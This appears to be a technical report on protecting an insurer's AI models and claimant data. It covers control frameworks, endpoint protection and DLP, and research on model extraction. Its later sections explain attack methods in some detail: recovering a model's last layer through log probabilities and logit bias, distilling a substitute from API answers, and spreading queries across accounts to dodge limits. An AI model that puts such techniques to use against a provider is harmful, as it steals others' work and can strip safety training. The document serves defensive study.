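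During evaluation, the team measures how many frauds the model catches among claims it has not seen. Mrs Berg's claim isn't one of them, and nobody tests whether the model will reproduce its training data. At deployment, the team copies the weights to four servers. Eight months later, an investigator submits a new claim that mentions the same surgeon and the same disorder. The model writes a short reason beside each score, and the reason for this claim refers to Mrs Berg's condition. Her diagnosis is now on the investigator's screen and in the application's log, and the investigator may paste it into an email.

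A DLP tool in the right place could have recognised Mrs Berg's name and diagnosis in the original export and again in the email, but it would have had no readable text to match in the model's weights. If she asked the insurer to erase her data, deleting the letter from the fine-tuning set would not change the model or any stolen copy of it. Removing her details from the notes during preparation would have protected her at every later stage.

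### Controls by stage in RAND's guide and the AI Controls Matrix

RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) combines a guide for developers and security staff with a tool that recommends controls based on the user's answers. The lifecycle part of the guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, arranges controls into four stages: design, develop, deploy and operate. Design covers most of the Alliance's preparation stage, and develop includes evaluation.

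RAND's lifecycle has no retirement stage. RAND marks decommissioning as relevant to design and operation, and its *Baseline Security Controls* puts the instruction to destroy discarded hardware under design. This placement is defensible because a team can destroy every copy only if it has kept track of them from the start. But someone closing down a service is unlikely to look for instructions under design. The US Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide* has a separate section on decommissioning.

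RAND links each control to threats listed by OWASP and by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group. It ranks the controls by a weighted sum of the threats each one addresses, as an estimate of how much risk the control could reduce. RAND presents this ranking only as a starting point. The threat labels for language models come from OWASP's 2023 edition, so they still include Model Theft.

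That label is common in the deployment stage, where RAND attaches it to 16 of 19 controls for model weights. Most of these concern encryption, access rights, isolated storage and physical security. None is endpoint protection or DLP, though one advises keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices, which would leave fewer endpoints to protect. In the develop stage, RAND recommends isolating training environments against model stealing, but checkpoints need the same measures as deployed weights from the first day of training. A team that waited for the deployment chapter before encrypting its weights would leave earlier checkpoints unencrypted.

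Two of the labels show the limits of the method. RAND lists regular backups as a measure against model theft, but each backup is another copy to steal, and only the advice to store it securely addresses theft. In the operate stage, RAND links request limits to denial of service but not to either of its theft labels, so a team that filtered RAND's controls by theft would miss one of the few that slow extraction. OWASP's 2025 list covers denial of service and model theft in one entry, and the Alliance's guidelines include model theft among the threats that API security should address.

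A label may also be missing because a table has limited space. RAND's full list links the monitoring of interactions with a model to 19 threats, including sensitive information disclosure, but its shorter table for the operate stage shows only three of them, and disclosure isn't one of the three. For the same reason, little can be concluded from the short table for evaluation, where none of the six controls has a label for theft or disclosure.

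The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix makes finer distinctions, classifying each control by type, ownership, place in the technical architecture, lifecycle stage and threat category. The Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* explains that both the stages and the threat categories follow the taxonomy. Open Security Architecture lists 13 controls for model security and 14 for endpoints, including anti-malware (UEM-09) and data loss prevention (UEM-11). The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) covers the endpoint controls for companies that use AI services, and its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers them for companies that build models.

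Anti-malware, judged by its function, is relevant to both threats at any stage where staff reach data or weights from a workstation, which could be all six. DLP fits best where readable private text crosses a monitored device or channel, as in preparation, evaluation and delivery. Among the model security controls, training pipeline security belongs mainly to development, and model signing to development and deployment. Bregkou lists protecting model weights among the purposes of these controls, although most of their titles concern documentation, integrity and resistance to attack. These assignments are interpretations of the controls' titles and functions, and the tags in the Alliance's spreadsheet may differ.

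The map helps find gaps. If the insurer's list of controls has nothing for weight theft during evaluation, the insurer should ask who received test copies. But the map shows only where a control is relevant. An anti-malware product that catches no intruders would have the same stage and threat tags as one that catches them all, even if the insurer forgot to install it on its GPU servers. Only tests or experience in use can establish whether a control works, because that depends on its coverage, its settings and the attacker.

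The table below shows which lifecycle stages each threat affects in the insurer's two systems. It is also an interpretation of the stage and threat definitions, not a copy of the Alliance's tags.

| Stage | Weight theft | Model extraction | Sensitive data disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The insurer has no weights of its own yet | No model of its own to query | Raw claims, labelled copies and exports on laptops |
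| Development | Checkpoints and adapters on servers, in shared storage and on workstations | Only by insiders who can run a checkpoint | Fine-tuning set, notebooks and error logs; memorisation begins |
| Evaluation and validation | Copies sent to testers | Testers with accounts can collect answers | Real claims in test sets; recited text in test findings |
| Deployment | Containers, registries, new servers and old versions | Possible once an API answers | Exposed credentials; retrieval stores and connectors with excessive access |
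| Delivery | Servers, registries, backups and administrators' accounts | Greatest opportunity, through ordinary or fraudulent accounts | Prompts, answers, logs, conversation memory and feedback |
| Service retirement | Archives, backups, discarded disks and testers' remaining copies | Ends when the last API closes, though saved answers remain usable | Archived claims, vendors' stored conversations, and weights that retain records |

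## What endpoint protection and data loss prevention are built to do

When somebody copies a folder of insurance claims from a laptop to a memory stick, endpoint protection examines the program doing the copying, and data loss prevention (DLP) examines the contents of the folder. Endpoint protection is unlikely to react if a claims handler copies the folder with the ordinary file manager. If malware encrypts the folder before sending it, DLP cannot read the contents, but endpoint protection may detect the malware. Whether either tool would detect the theft of the insurer's fraud model depends on what the tool can recognise and which machine it runs on.

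### How endpoint protection recognises an attack

Endpoint protection runs an agent on the device, a program with extensive rights that reports to a central console. Its oldest method is to check files for signatures of known malicious programs. A signature is either a hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) or a distinctive sequence of bytes. When a user opens an attachment, the agent pauses the request, computes the file's hash and blocks the file if the hash is on its list. Hash matching rarely causes false alarms, but an attacker can change the hash by changing a single byte. Byte sequences often survive small changes, but someone must first have caught and analysed an earlier copy of the program.

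Behavioural detection can catch programs that no analyst has examined. The agent records which program started which, what files each one opened and what network addresses it contacted. Rules or a trained model then score the sequence. For example, a word processor might open a claimant's letter and start a command shell, which downloads a second program that reads the browser's login tokens. Each step can have an innocent explanation, but the sequence is rare outside an attack. EDR products keep the records, so an analyst can later work out which files the attacker opened.

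Once the agent detects an attack, it can stop the program, quarantine the file or isolate the device. Isolation blocks every network connection except the one to the console. This interrupts an upload but can't recover data already sent. A thief can copy the fraud model in a little over two minutes, so an analyst who needs ten minutes to confirm an alert will isolate the device too late.

Device health checks apply before anyone has detected an attack. A management system records whether each laptop has an encrypted disk and a working, up-to-date agent, and other services can refuse devices that fail. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that AI customers make access to internal applications and data depend on such checks. The checks may also stop a thief from using the handler's stolen login token on another computer, but only if the claims assistant verifies the device at every request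 and not just at login.

### How DLP recognises sensitive data

The simplest DLP method is to search for a pattern. The *Security Standard* (2026) on DLP from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions gives the example of National Insurance numbers, which consist of two letters, six digits and a final letter. Unrelated reference numbers can have the same form, so DLP tools also use checksums where they exist. The last digit of a payment card number, for instance, depends on all the others. To test 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that payment companies use for trials, the tool doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right. It subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The number passes because the total, 30, is a multiple of 10. This test removes about 90 per cent of accidental matches. Both methods are poorly suited to finding information such as a diagnosis,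 which has no fixed form or checksum.

Exact-data matching checks outgoing text against the organisation's own records. The insurer supplies a table of claimants' names, policy numbers and dates of birth, and the tool stores a hash of each value so that the readable table doesn't have to be kept on every laptop. The tool then hashes the words and numbers in outgoing text and looks for several matches from the same row. A rule might require a surname and a policy number that belong together, so that a surname alone doesn't trigger it. The insurer has to update the table as new claims arrive.

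Document fingerprinting protects longer texts. The tool breaks a document into short overlapping runs of words, perhaps eight at a time, hashes each run and keeps a selection of the hashes. If a handler copies three paragraphs of a surgeon's letter into an email, many runs will match even though the rest of the email is new. A paraphrase or a translation won't match because its runs are different.

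A trained classifier is a model that has learned from examples to distinguish, say, medical reports from ordinary correspondence. It can recognise a report about a patient who isn't in any table, but somebody has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm. Labelling is simpler: a person or a program attaches a tag such as "confidential" to a file, and the DLP tool reads the tag. The Department for Work and Pensions requires its tools to act on such labels. A label works for any type of file but usually doesn't carry over when somebody copies text out of the file.

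Methods designed for text are of little use on model weights, which are long sequences of numbers without names or sentences. A tool can recognise a weights file by its label, hash, type or size, but a thief can change all four. For example, rounding each number to half as many bits halves the file size and changes the hash, and the model often still works almost as well.

The table shows how the five methods apply to four things that might leave the insurer. The entries are based on how the methods work, and commercial products usually combine several methods.

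| Method | Pasted medical report with name and policy number | Handler's own summary, without names | Weights file, unchanged | Weights in a password-protected archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern and checksum | Matches the policy number | No match | No match | No match |
| Exact-data matching | Matches, if the claimant is in the table | No match | No match | No match |
| Fingerprint or file hash | Matches, if the insurer indexed the report | No match | Matches, if the insurer registered the file | No match |
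| Trained classifier | Probably matches | May match on the medical language | No match from a text classifier | No match |
| Label | Usually lost in pasting | No label | Matches, if someone labelled the file | Usually hidden or lost |

A DLP tool can also block every archive it cannot open. This would stop the password-protected copy of the weights, but it would also block the encrypted files that handlers legitimately exchange with hospitals.

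### Where the inspection happens

The Alabama Office of Information Technology's *Data Loss Prevention* (2022) describes rules for data in use on a device, in motion across a network and at rest in storage. On the device, an agent can intercept printing, copying to a memory stick and clipboard use. A browser extension can read text that a user pastes into a website before the browser encrypts it.

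A network gateway inspects traffic on its way to the internet. The software company VMware documents one such service, which examines uploaded files and text entered into web pages and can then skip, log or block them. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a gateway can read it only by ending the encrypted connection and opening a second one to the website. The laptop must therefore trust a certificate that the organisation controls. Where traffic stays encrypted, the Department for Work and Pensions requires DLP checks before encryption. It also wants regular assessments of the DLP tools on devices, since only those tools can then inspect the content.

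A DLP tool scans a cloud application's stored files and sharing settings through the application's API. It could find a claims file that the assistant's vendor has made visible to every handler, even if no laptop ever held a copy. But the vendor has to offer such a connection, and the tool might not scan a file until after somebody has opened it.

An organisation also has to choose what happens when a rule matches. The Department for Work and Pensions starts every new deployment by only logging matches, then moves to notifying users and finally to blocking, with the data owner's approval at each step. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose the insurer's staff paste 20,000 pieces of text into websites each day, of which 100 contain medical details. A classifier that flags 95 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest would produce 95 correct alerts and 398 false ones. Blocking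 from the first day would interrupt legitimate work about four times as often as it stopped a disclosure.

### What the AI Controls Matrix asks for

The matrix's controls on anti-malware (UEM-09) and DLP (UEM-11) are one sentence each. Both require organisations to configure their managed endpoints with the technology, and under UEM-11 a risk assessment should determine the rules. The details are in the guidelines for each role, which the Alliance released with version 1.1 in June 2026.

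For UEM-09, the Cloud Security Alliance asks model providers to install agents on developers' computers, servers that hold training data, and test machines. The agents should scan code, data sets and model files for malicious content. The Alliance's auditors extend the requirement to GPU servers and check that staff verify the model's integrity after removing malware. Most of these measures deal with malicious code getting in. Theft comes up mainly after an infection, when staff are supposed to investigate whether the malware reached source code or data. The Alliance also suggests exempting known development tools from scanning, which can slow a machine down, but this would help a thief who used an exempted tool to copy the weights.

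UEM-11 deals with data loss more directly. The Cloud Security Alliance wants a model provider's DLP rules to cover model artefacts, training data and inference outputs (the model's answers), and to connect with its data pipelines and model registries. It advises the provider to define categories such as proprietary model files and API keys, then block or flag unauthorised copying to memory sticks, browser uploads, and transfers by email or messaging on development machines.

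Auditors also look for a way to handle legitimate large exports, since developers routinely copy checkpoints between sites and send models to outside testers. But a rule that lets a whole team export large files at any time would also let a thief do so after taking over one team member's account. An exception limited to one file, one destination and one afternoon would be much less useful to the thief.

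For customers, the Cloud Security Alliance suggests monitoring the clipboard or keystrokes for signs that an employee is putting a client's record into a web chatbot, then warning the employee or blocking the action. It also mentions screenshots of an internal AI dashboard pasted into a chat, which a tool can check only if it recognises text in images. Monitoring keystrokes is intrusive, and the guidance recommends a privacy impact assessment before an organisation turns on data loss prevention for sensitive or regulated data.

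### The exception for cloud providers

The shared implementation guidance for both controls is labelled "Applicable to all actors except CSP" (cloud service provider). On its own, that exclusion would leave a large gap in coverage of the fraud model, which runs on rented servers.

The gap is smaller than the label suggests, because the exception seems to take cloud providers out of the joint programme but leave the controls themselves in force. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)*, auditors still check cloud providers on UEM-09 and UEM-11, looking for automated scanning of API transfers, file uploads and container volumes (the storage attached to packaged software). The webinar platform BrightTALK's summary of a session on the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix also describes separate but complementary roles for providers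 and customers in endpoint security.

Under the shared guidance, the other parties tell one another about DLP alerts and investigate them together. If the insurer left that programme, it would have to secure the same promise from its cloud company by contract.

The insurer's own tools also have a technical limit on rented machines. If the insurer rents a virtual machine, it can install an agent inside, but the agent would record nothing if an administrator at the cloud company, or a thief with that administrator's account, copied the machine's entire virtual disk from outside. If the insurer rents a managed service instead, it may not be able to install an agent at all.

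Protection then depends on controls in the data centre. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check physical access logs, encryption of stored model files, records of who opened those files, and monitoring for unusual use of computing resources. These controls can produce evidence of weight theft without anyone reading the files. They are less useful for private data. Auditors are supposed to confirm that a provider's input logs leave out sensitive customer data unless the service needs it. This protects privacy but limits what the provider could later search for. The published checklist for output monitoring, the control most relevant to model extraction, covers clock synchronisation instead, apparently because someone pasted in the text for another control.

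### What the ATT&CK mapping can establish

MITRE, which publishes the ATLAS catalogue, also maintains ATT&CK, an older and larger catalogue of what attackers do in ordinary computer systems. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that MITRE runs with industry, has mapped the controls in the Cloud Controls Matrix to the ATT&CK techniques they help prevent. Bregkou describes the AI Controls Matrix as a superset of the older Cloud Controls Matrix, and the text of UEM-11 is the same in both, so the mapping for UEM-11 applies to both.

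The mapping links UEM-11 to 13 entries. Three are ways to collect data on a machine the attacker already controls: searching its drives, searching removable media plugged into it, and gathering files by script. The other ten are ways to get data out, for example on a memory stick, through a website, over the malware's own communication channel or into another cloud account. Four of the 13 are narrower versions of others on the list, which leaves nine distinct techniques.

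The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists different entries for UEM-09, including persuading a user to run a malicious file, altering system processes and hiding traces. This split matches how the tools work, since anti-malware mostly addresses how attackers get onto a machine and stay there, while DLP addresses what they take from it.

The mapping records analysts' judgement about what a control is for. The 13 entries use almost the same explanatory sentence, and none cites a test. At least one link seems to overstate what a tool on an endpoint can do. If an intruder uses an administrator's account to copy the fraud model from the insurer's cloud storage to another cloud account, the file moves between the cloud company's machines. An agent on the administrator's laptop might record a short command if the intruder worked from that laptop, but the 16-gigabyte file would never pass through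 it. Only a DLP tool or an access log inside the cloud could record the transfer.

None of the 13 entries concerns model extraction. The mapping draws on version 17.1 of ATT&CK, which has no entry for extraction by query, so the analysts could not have linked DLP to it. The omission is therefore not evidence that DLP can't stop model extraction.

MITRE ATLAS lists model extraction as *Extract AI Model*, a narrower version of *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that conventional security models remain essential but don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces.

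Newer catalogues do not settle the matter either. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces that version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October, adds techniques focused on AI, but the mapping predates that version. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, reproduces the ATLAS entry for extraction. It links attacks to defences through the digital objects both involve, such as files or network traffic, but nobody has yet entered any objects for extraction. In both cases the link is missing because the cataloguing is unfinished, so the case for or against DLP has to rest on what the tool can observe.

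### What an agent on a laptop can observe

The two tools have the best chance of catching model theft when it involves copying a file. If a member of the data team drags a checkpoint of the fraud model from a workstation to a memory stick, the DLP agent can observe the file, the user and the destination before the copy finishes. If malware does the copying, endpoint protection may also react to the malware. On a GPU server, the program that serves the model normally reads the weights when it starts, so an agent could raise an alert if any other program reads all 16 gigabytes. Backup software would need an exception, which a thief might then exploit.

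When a handler pastes Mrs Berg's medical report into a public chatbot from a company laptop, endpoint protection records a normal browser contacting a normal website, so it doesn't intervene. A DLP agent or browser extension can read the text and the address, and can warn the handler before the browser sends the report. After that, it can't determine whether the chatbot's provider stores the report, trains on it or shows it to somebody else. The handler can also get past most of the methods in the table, perhaps unintentionally, by describing the case in their own words.

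The insurer loses even this chance when the handler uses a personal phone. The handler can read the report on the laptop's screen and type it into a chatbot on the phone, or photograph it. The laptop's agent can record that the handler opened the report, but that looks like normal work. The phone has no agent and uses a mobile network that the insurer does not control. A device health check could stop the phone from opening the claims assistant, but not from photographing the screen. The insurer would instead have to limit who can open the report, or provide an approved assistant so that the handler does not need the phone.

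In the fourth case, a competitor of the hosted model's developer opens an account and queries the API from its own office, so the traffic never passes through a laptop belonging to the developer or the insurer. The competitor's computers may well have DLP agents, but the competitor has configured them to protect its own secrets. An agent on the GPU server would record the usual program loading the weights and answering requests, just as it would when the insurer's handlers use the model.

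### Whether DLP could detect model extraction

In its 2023 entry on model theft, OWASP nevertheless named DLP as an example of a technique for detecting extraction, but did not explain where the tool would run or what it would look for. An agent on staff laptops would not detect extraction by a remote customer, so the most plausible place is the provider's API gateway, where a DLP tool could inspect every answer before the customer receives it.

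At the gateway, a data loss prevention tool could block an answer that contained a patient's policy number, an API key or a long passage from a confidential system prompt. This would help against sensitive data disclosure, but model extraction doesn't depend on such answers. An imitator who asks for explanations of contract law receives the same sort of text as a law student. The provider is harmed by the size and variety of the whole collection, even though no single answer contains anything it wants to keep secret.

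The tool could instead count how much text each account receives. Suppose an imitator wants a million answers of about two kilobytes each, or about two gigabytes in total. Spread over 100 accounts and 90 days, that is about 111 answers, or roughly 220 kilobytes, per account per day. Many honest business customers would receive more. To find the imitator, the provider would have to link the 100 accounts through shared payment details, similar timing or similar questions.

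This work is better described as usage monitoring than as DLP, because it relies on patterns across many requests, not on recognising sensitive content. OWASP's later advice is consistent with this. None of the 15 measures in its 2025 entry mentions DLP, though they include logging with anomaly detection. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a separate guide to AI security, recommends monitoring use where attacks may unfold over time, and treats a series of events as possible evidence of an attack.

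The 2023 suggestion works in one situation, when the answers accumulate on a device the model's owner manages. A researcher at the developer might run an unreleased checkpoint, save a million answers to a file on a company workstation and upload the file to a private account. A DLP rule for inference outputs, of the kind UEM-11 calls for, could stop that upload if the developer labels the outputs or registers where its staff store them.

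## Experiments on copying a model through its interface

A competitor with only an API account has to work from the model's answers. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a study of copying models that grade other models' answers, distinguishes component extraction, which recovers internal parts of the model such as weights or details of the architecture, from functionality extraction, which trains a substitute that behaves like the original. Researchers have recovered the last layer of two commercial models almost exactly, for a few dollars each, but have found no way to reach the other layers. Functionality extraction has worked more widely, though the substitutes gained only part of the original's ability. Several defences against it failed once the imitator made a small extra effort.

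### Recovering the last layer from output scores

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack to recover precise weights from commercial language models. The attack relied on API features that providers have since restricted, so it is now mostly of historical interest, but it explains those restrictions.

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector *v*, and the last layer multiplies it by a fixed matrix *W* that has one row per token:

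scores = *W* × *v*

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. The first LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. The scores therefore can't all vary independently, and an outsider can measure the number of independent directions in which they vary.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (0, 5), which the attacker never sees.

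| Token | Row of *W* (secret) | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| E | 1, 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Every score for prompt 3 equals three times the score for prompt 1 minus the score for prompt 2. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of those two columns, so the number of independent columns, called the rank, is two, which is the hidden dimension. With a real model, the attacker keeps sending prompts until new scores stop adding independent columns. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the count levelled off at almost exactly that number.

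The scores also reveal *W*, but not in its original coordinates. The attacker can use the columns for prompts 1 and 2 as a stand-in, which gives token A the row (1, 3), B the row (2, 1) and C the row (3, 4). C's row is the sum of A's and B's, just as in the secret matrix, and all other linear relations between rows hold too. But the attacker can't tell that A's true row is (1, 0), because every score would stay the same if the developer replaced *W* with *W* × *G*, where *G* is any invertible two-by-two matrix, and the earlier layers produced *G*⁻¹ × *v* instead of *v*. Knowing the architecture narrows the choices of *G*. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that a normalisation step in many models places the hidden vectors on a sphere, so the scores lie on an ellipsoid whose shape limits *G* to a rotation or reflection.

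Commercial APIs did not return every token's score. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, along with a fixed reference token, and calculated each token's score relative to the reference. They tried this on five models with OpenAI's permission.

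| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost to find it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, and then deleted the data.

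OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The researchers' suggested remedies included a ban on using the bias and the log probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing log probabilities does not fully prevent the attack, because an attacker can adjust the bias until a different token ranks first and infer the scores from that. Removing the bias as well would hurt developers who use it to keep output within a required format. According to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, few commercial models still return token probabilities.

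The method stops at the last layer because the rank argument works only for a plain matrix multiplication. Earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, so their outputs don't combine in fixed proportions, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack. Older attacks recovered whole networks, but those networks were tiny and accepted continuous numbers as input, so an attacker could change an input slightly and measure the effect. A language model accepts only whole tokens. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* looks one layer deeper and finds that scores can reveal a bottleneck there, which is information about the model's design rather than its weights.

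The last layer is also a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, it holds 32,000 × 8,192 parameters, or about 0.4 per cent of the total, which is not enough to run the model. The hidden dimension gives some indication of the model's overall size, which developers often keep secret, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of an attacker copying the layer.

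### Training a substitute on the answers

Distillation needs only text, so it still works when an API hides every score. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tried it on GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model from March 2026. Its API returns an answer and a short summary of the model's reasoning but hides the full reasoning. The researchers collected 10,000 answers for $173.28. A helper model then wrote plausible reasoning for each answer, and they trained a student on the result. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters.

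The table shows the student's scores, in per cent, after training on different material. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics, and LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks. The strong helper learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open model about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, and the weak helper learned from the reasoning of a much smaller model.

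| Training material | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| Answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Answers with reasoning from the strong helper | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 |
| Answers with reasoning from the weak helper | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning and answers | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
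| The small model's own reasoning and answers | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 |
| *GPT-5.4 mini itself* | 91.4 | 85.1 | 66.9 |

With the strong helper, the student closed about 24 per cent of the gap to its teacher in mathematics, 27 per cent on JEEBench and none of it in programming. More answers helped in mathematics, where the student reached 80.8 per cent after 15,000 answers and closed nearly half the gap.

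These gains overstate how much the student learned from GPT-5.4 mini. Training on DeepSeek-R1's own output, without querying GPT-5.4 mini, gave the same JEEBench score and a higher programming score. The contribution of GPT-5.4 mini is clearer with the weak helper, where its answers raised the student well above the level reached by training on the helper's own reasoning. But that student finished only 2 points above its untrained score in mathematics and 3 points above on JEEBench. An imitator gains most from querying a model that is much better than any it can download.

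Gains are larger when the student starts weak. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, as the teacher. They collected about 75,000 of its answers, covering ten versions of each training question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After training on these answers, Llama-3.1-8B, which had no prior training in following instructions, rose from 43.6 to 73.4 per cent on the test questions, and DeepSeek-Math-7B rose from 23.7 to 73.2 per cent. Part of this gain probably comes from learning to lay out an answer properly, which almost any competent teacher could provide.

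A student model trained on a target model's answers can learn to solve problems without closely copying the target's wording. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction methods with 1,000 queries each, using Llama-3.3-70B as the target and an 8-billion-parameter student. A method that kept only the short final answers had an average accuracy of 61.05 per cent, against 61.10 for plain imitation of full answers, but it scored only 0.07 against 0.34 on similarity to the target's wording. More queries did not reliably help. Between 100 and 10,000 queries, the accuracy of plain imitation stayed near 61 per cent while its output grew repetitive.

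*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites evidence that distilled models often lose the teacher's training to refuse dangerous requests. Unauthorised distillation is therefore a safety problem for the provider as well as a commercial one.

### What hiding the reasoning changes

Developers of reasoning models now commonly show users only the answer or a summary of the model's reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' test, this worked well against the simplest imitator. A student model trained on the answers alone became slightly worse at mathematics and nearly unable to program, and adding the summaries made it worse still. The helper model's invented reasoning restored much of the training value, even though nobody could check whether it matched GPT-5.4 mini's hidden reasoning. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes copying harder but does not prevent it.

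The evidence on summaries conflicts. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models trained directly on summaries from commercial models gained some ability. The results may differ because of the style of the summaries and the student's starting point. A provider therefore can't assume that its own summaries are useless for training.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured the effect of removing the written reasoning from 10,000 answers by Qwen3-14B, an open model, before training the same 7-billion-parameter student on them. The student scored 31.4 per cent on MATH500, compared with 67.8 per cent after training on the full answers. Its programming score rose slightly, from 91.5 to 93.9 per cent, perhaps because a finished program already contains its own logic.

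Jiang also reports that the defence cut the accuracy of the mathematics answers users received from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent, and treats this as the trade-off for hiding reasoning. But deleting the reasoning after a model has reached its answer should not make the answer wrong. The fall suggests that the deletion also damaged or removed many final answers. If so, the student trained on damaged material, and the defence looks both more effective and more harmful to accuracy than it is. The more ordinary drawback is that users can no longer check the steps. *Hiding in Plain Sight* adds that summaries can introduce false statements and leave out key steps.

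### How far the results apply to a commercial service

Among the studies here, only those by Carlini et al. and Zhang et al. report detailed results from a commercial model. Most of the other experiments use open models as stand-ins, which lets researchers switch a defence on and off and compare the outcomes. A successful experiment shows that anyone with the same access could use the method at roughly the stated price. It doesn't show how much a well-funded company could gain, because the student models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and most of the training sets were small. A company could train a far larger student on millions of answers, then continue training it by other methods.

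The tests also tend to measure abilities that are easy to mark. A student that does well on school mathematics may still be a poor substitute for the claims assistant, which has to read policy wordings and handle unusual cases. Some students had probably already been trained on similar problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's developers had already tuned it for MATH500, which would explain why further training sometimes lowered its score.

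The researchers did not have to avoid detection, because OpenAI had approved Carlini and colleagues' attack and the experiments on open models involved no provider that might suspend an account. Laboratory results can't be used to estimate how likely a real campaign is to go undetected, which depends on the provider's monitoring and the imitator's behavior.

### Limits on queries and accounts

Limiting each account's requests slows extraction in proportion to the number of queries required, which is often small. An attacker could collect the 10,000 answers that Zhang and colleagues bought by asking about one question a day from each of 100 accounts for 90 days. A limit low enough to prevent this would make the service useless to honest customers. A limit would hinder the linear-algebra attack more, since that attack took up to 4 million queries just to find babbage's hidden dimension.

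Linking an attacker's accounts would help, but Carlini and colleagues note that enforcing a limit across accounts requires pooling all users' queries, which creates its own privacy risk. The attacker's strongest response is to make the accounts look unrelated.

Diao and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't need to identify linked accounts. A language model chooses among likely tokens at random, and the provider controls the random numbers. Under their method, these numbers depend on the topic of a question and on how many questions the account has already asked about it. Two accounts that each ask their first question about compound interest therefore get the same random numbers and tend to get similar answers, so fifty accounts collect many near-copies instead of fifty independent answers. In the simplest case, every account receives the same series of outputs. The bound on the gap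 between the student's error on its training data and on new data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* instead of 1/√(*KT*), where *K* is the number of accounts and *T* the number of queries per account. With 50 accounts, this bound is about seven times as large as it would be with independent answers.

The language experiments assumed that the method matched related questions 70 per cent of the time. Under that assumption, students lost 19 to 44 per cent of the improvement they would otherwise have made. Llama-3.1-8B still rose to 62.7 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 73.4 per cent without the defence. The effect depends heavily on matching quality. In a parallel experiment with image generators, the defence barely harmed the student when matching was weaker and random numbers were partly shared.

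A customer with a single account loses nothing, because each answer still has the same probabilities as before. An organisation that sends similar questions from many accounts gets less varied answers, so Diao and colleagues recommend offering such customers an exemption. An imitator could respond by sending all questions on a given topic from one account, or by rewording them so that the provider files them under different topics. The imitator would first have to work out how the provider groups questions, which is difficult but possible. Distillation across many topics also weakens the defence, because fewer questions are similar.

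### Detecting the pattern of questions

Extraction queries may also differ from ordinary traffic in their mixture of topics. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare each window of 1,500 incoming questions with earlier traffic that the provider believes to be honest. They convert every question into an embedding, add the average similarity within the new window to the average within the earlier sample, and subtract twice the average similarity between the two. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same mixture of questions. The detector flags a window if its result exceeds 95 per cent of the results from comparing honest traffic with itself.

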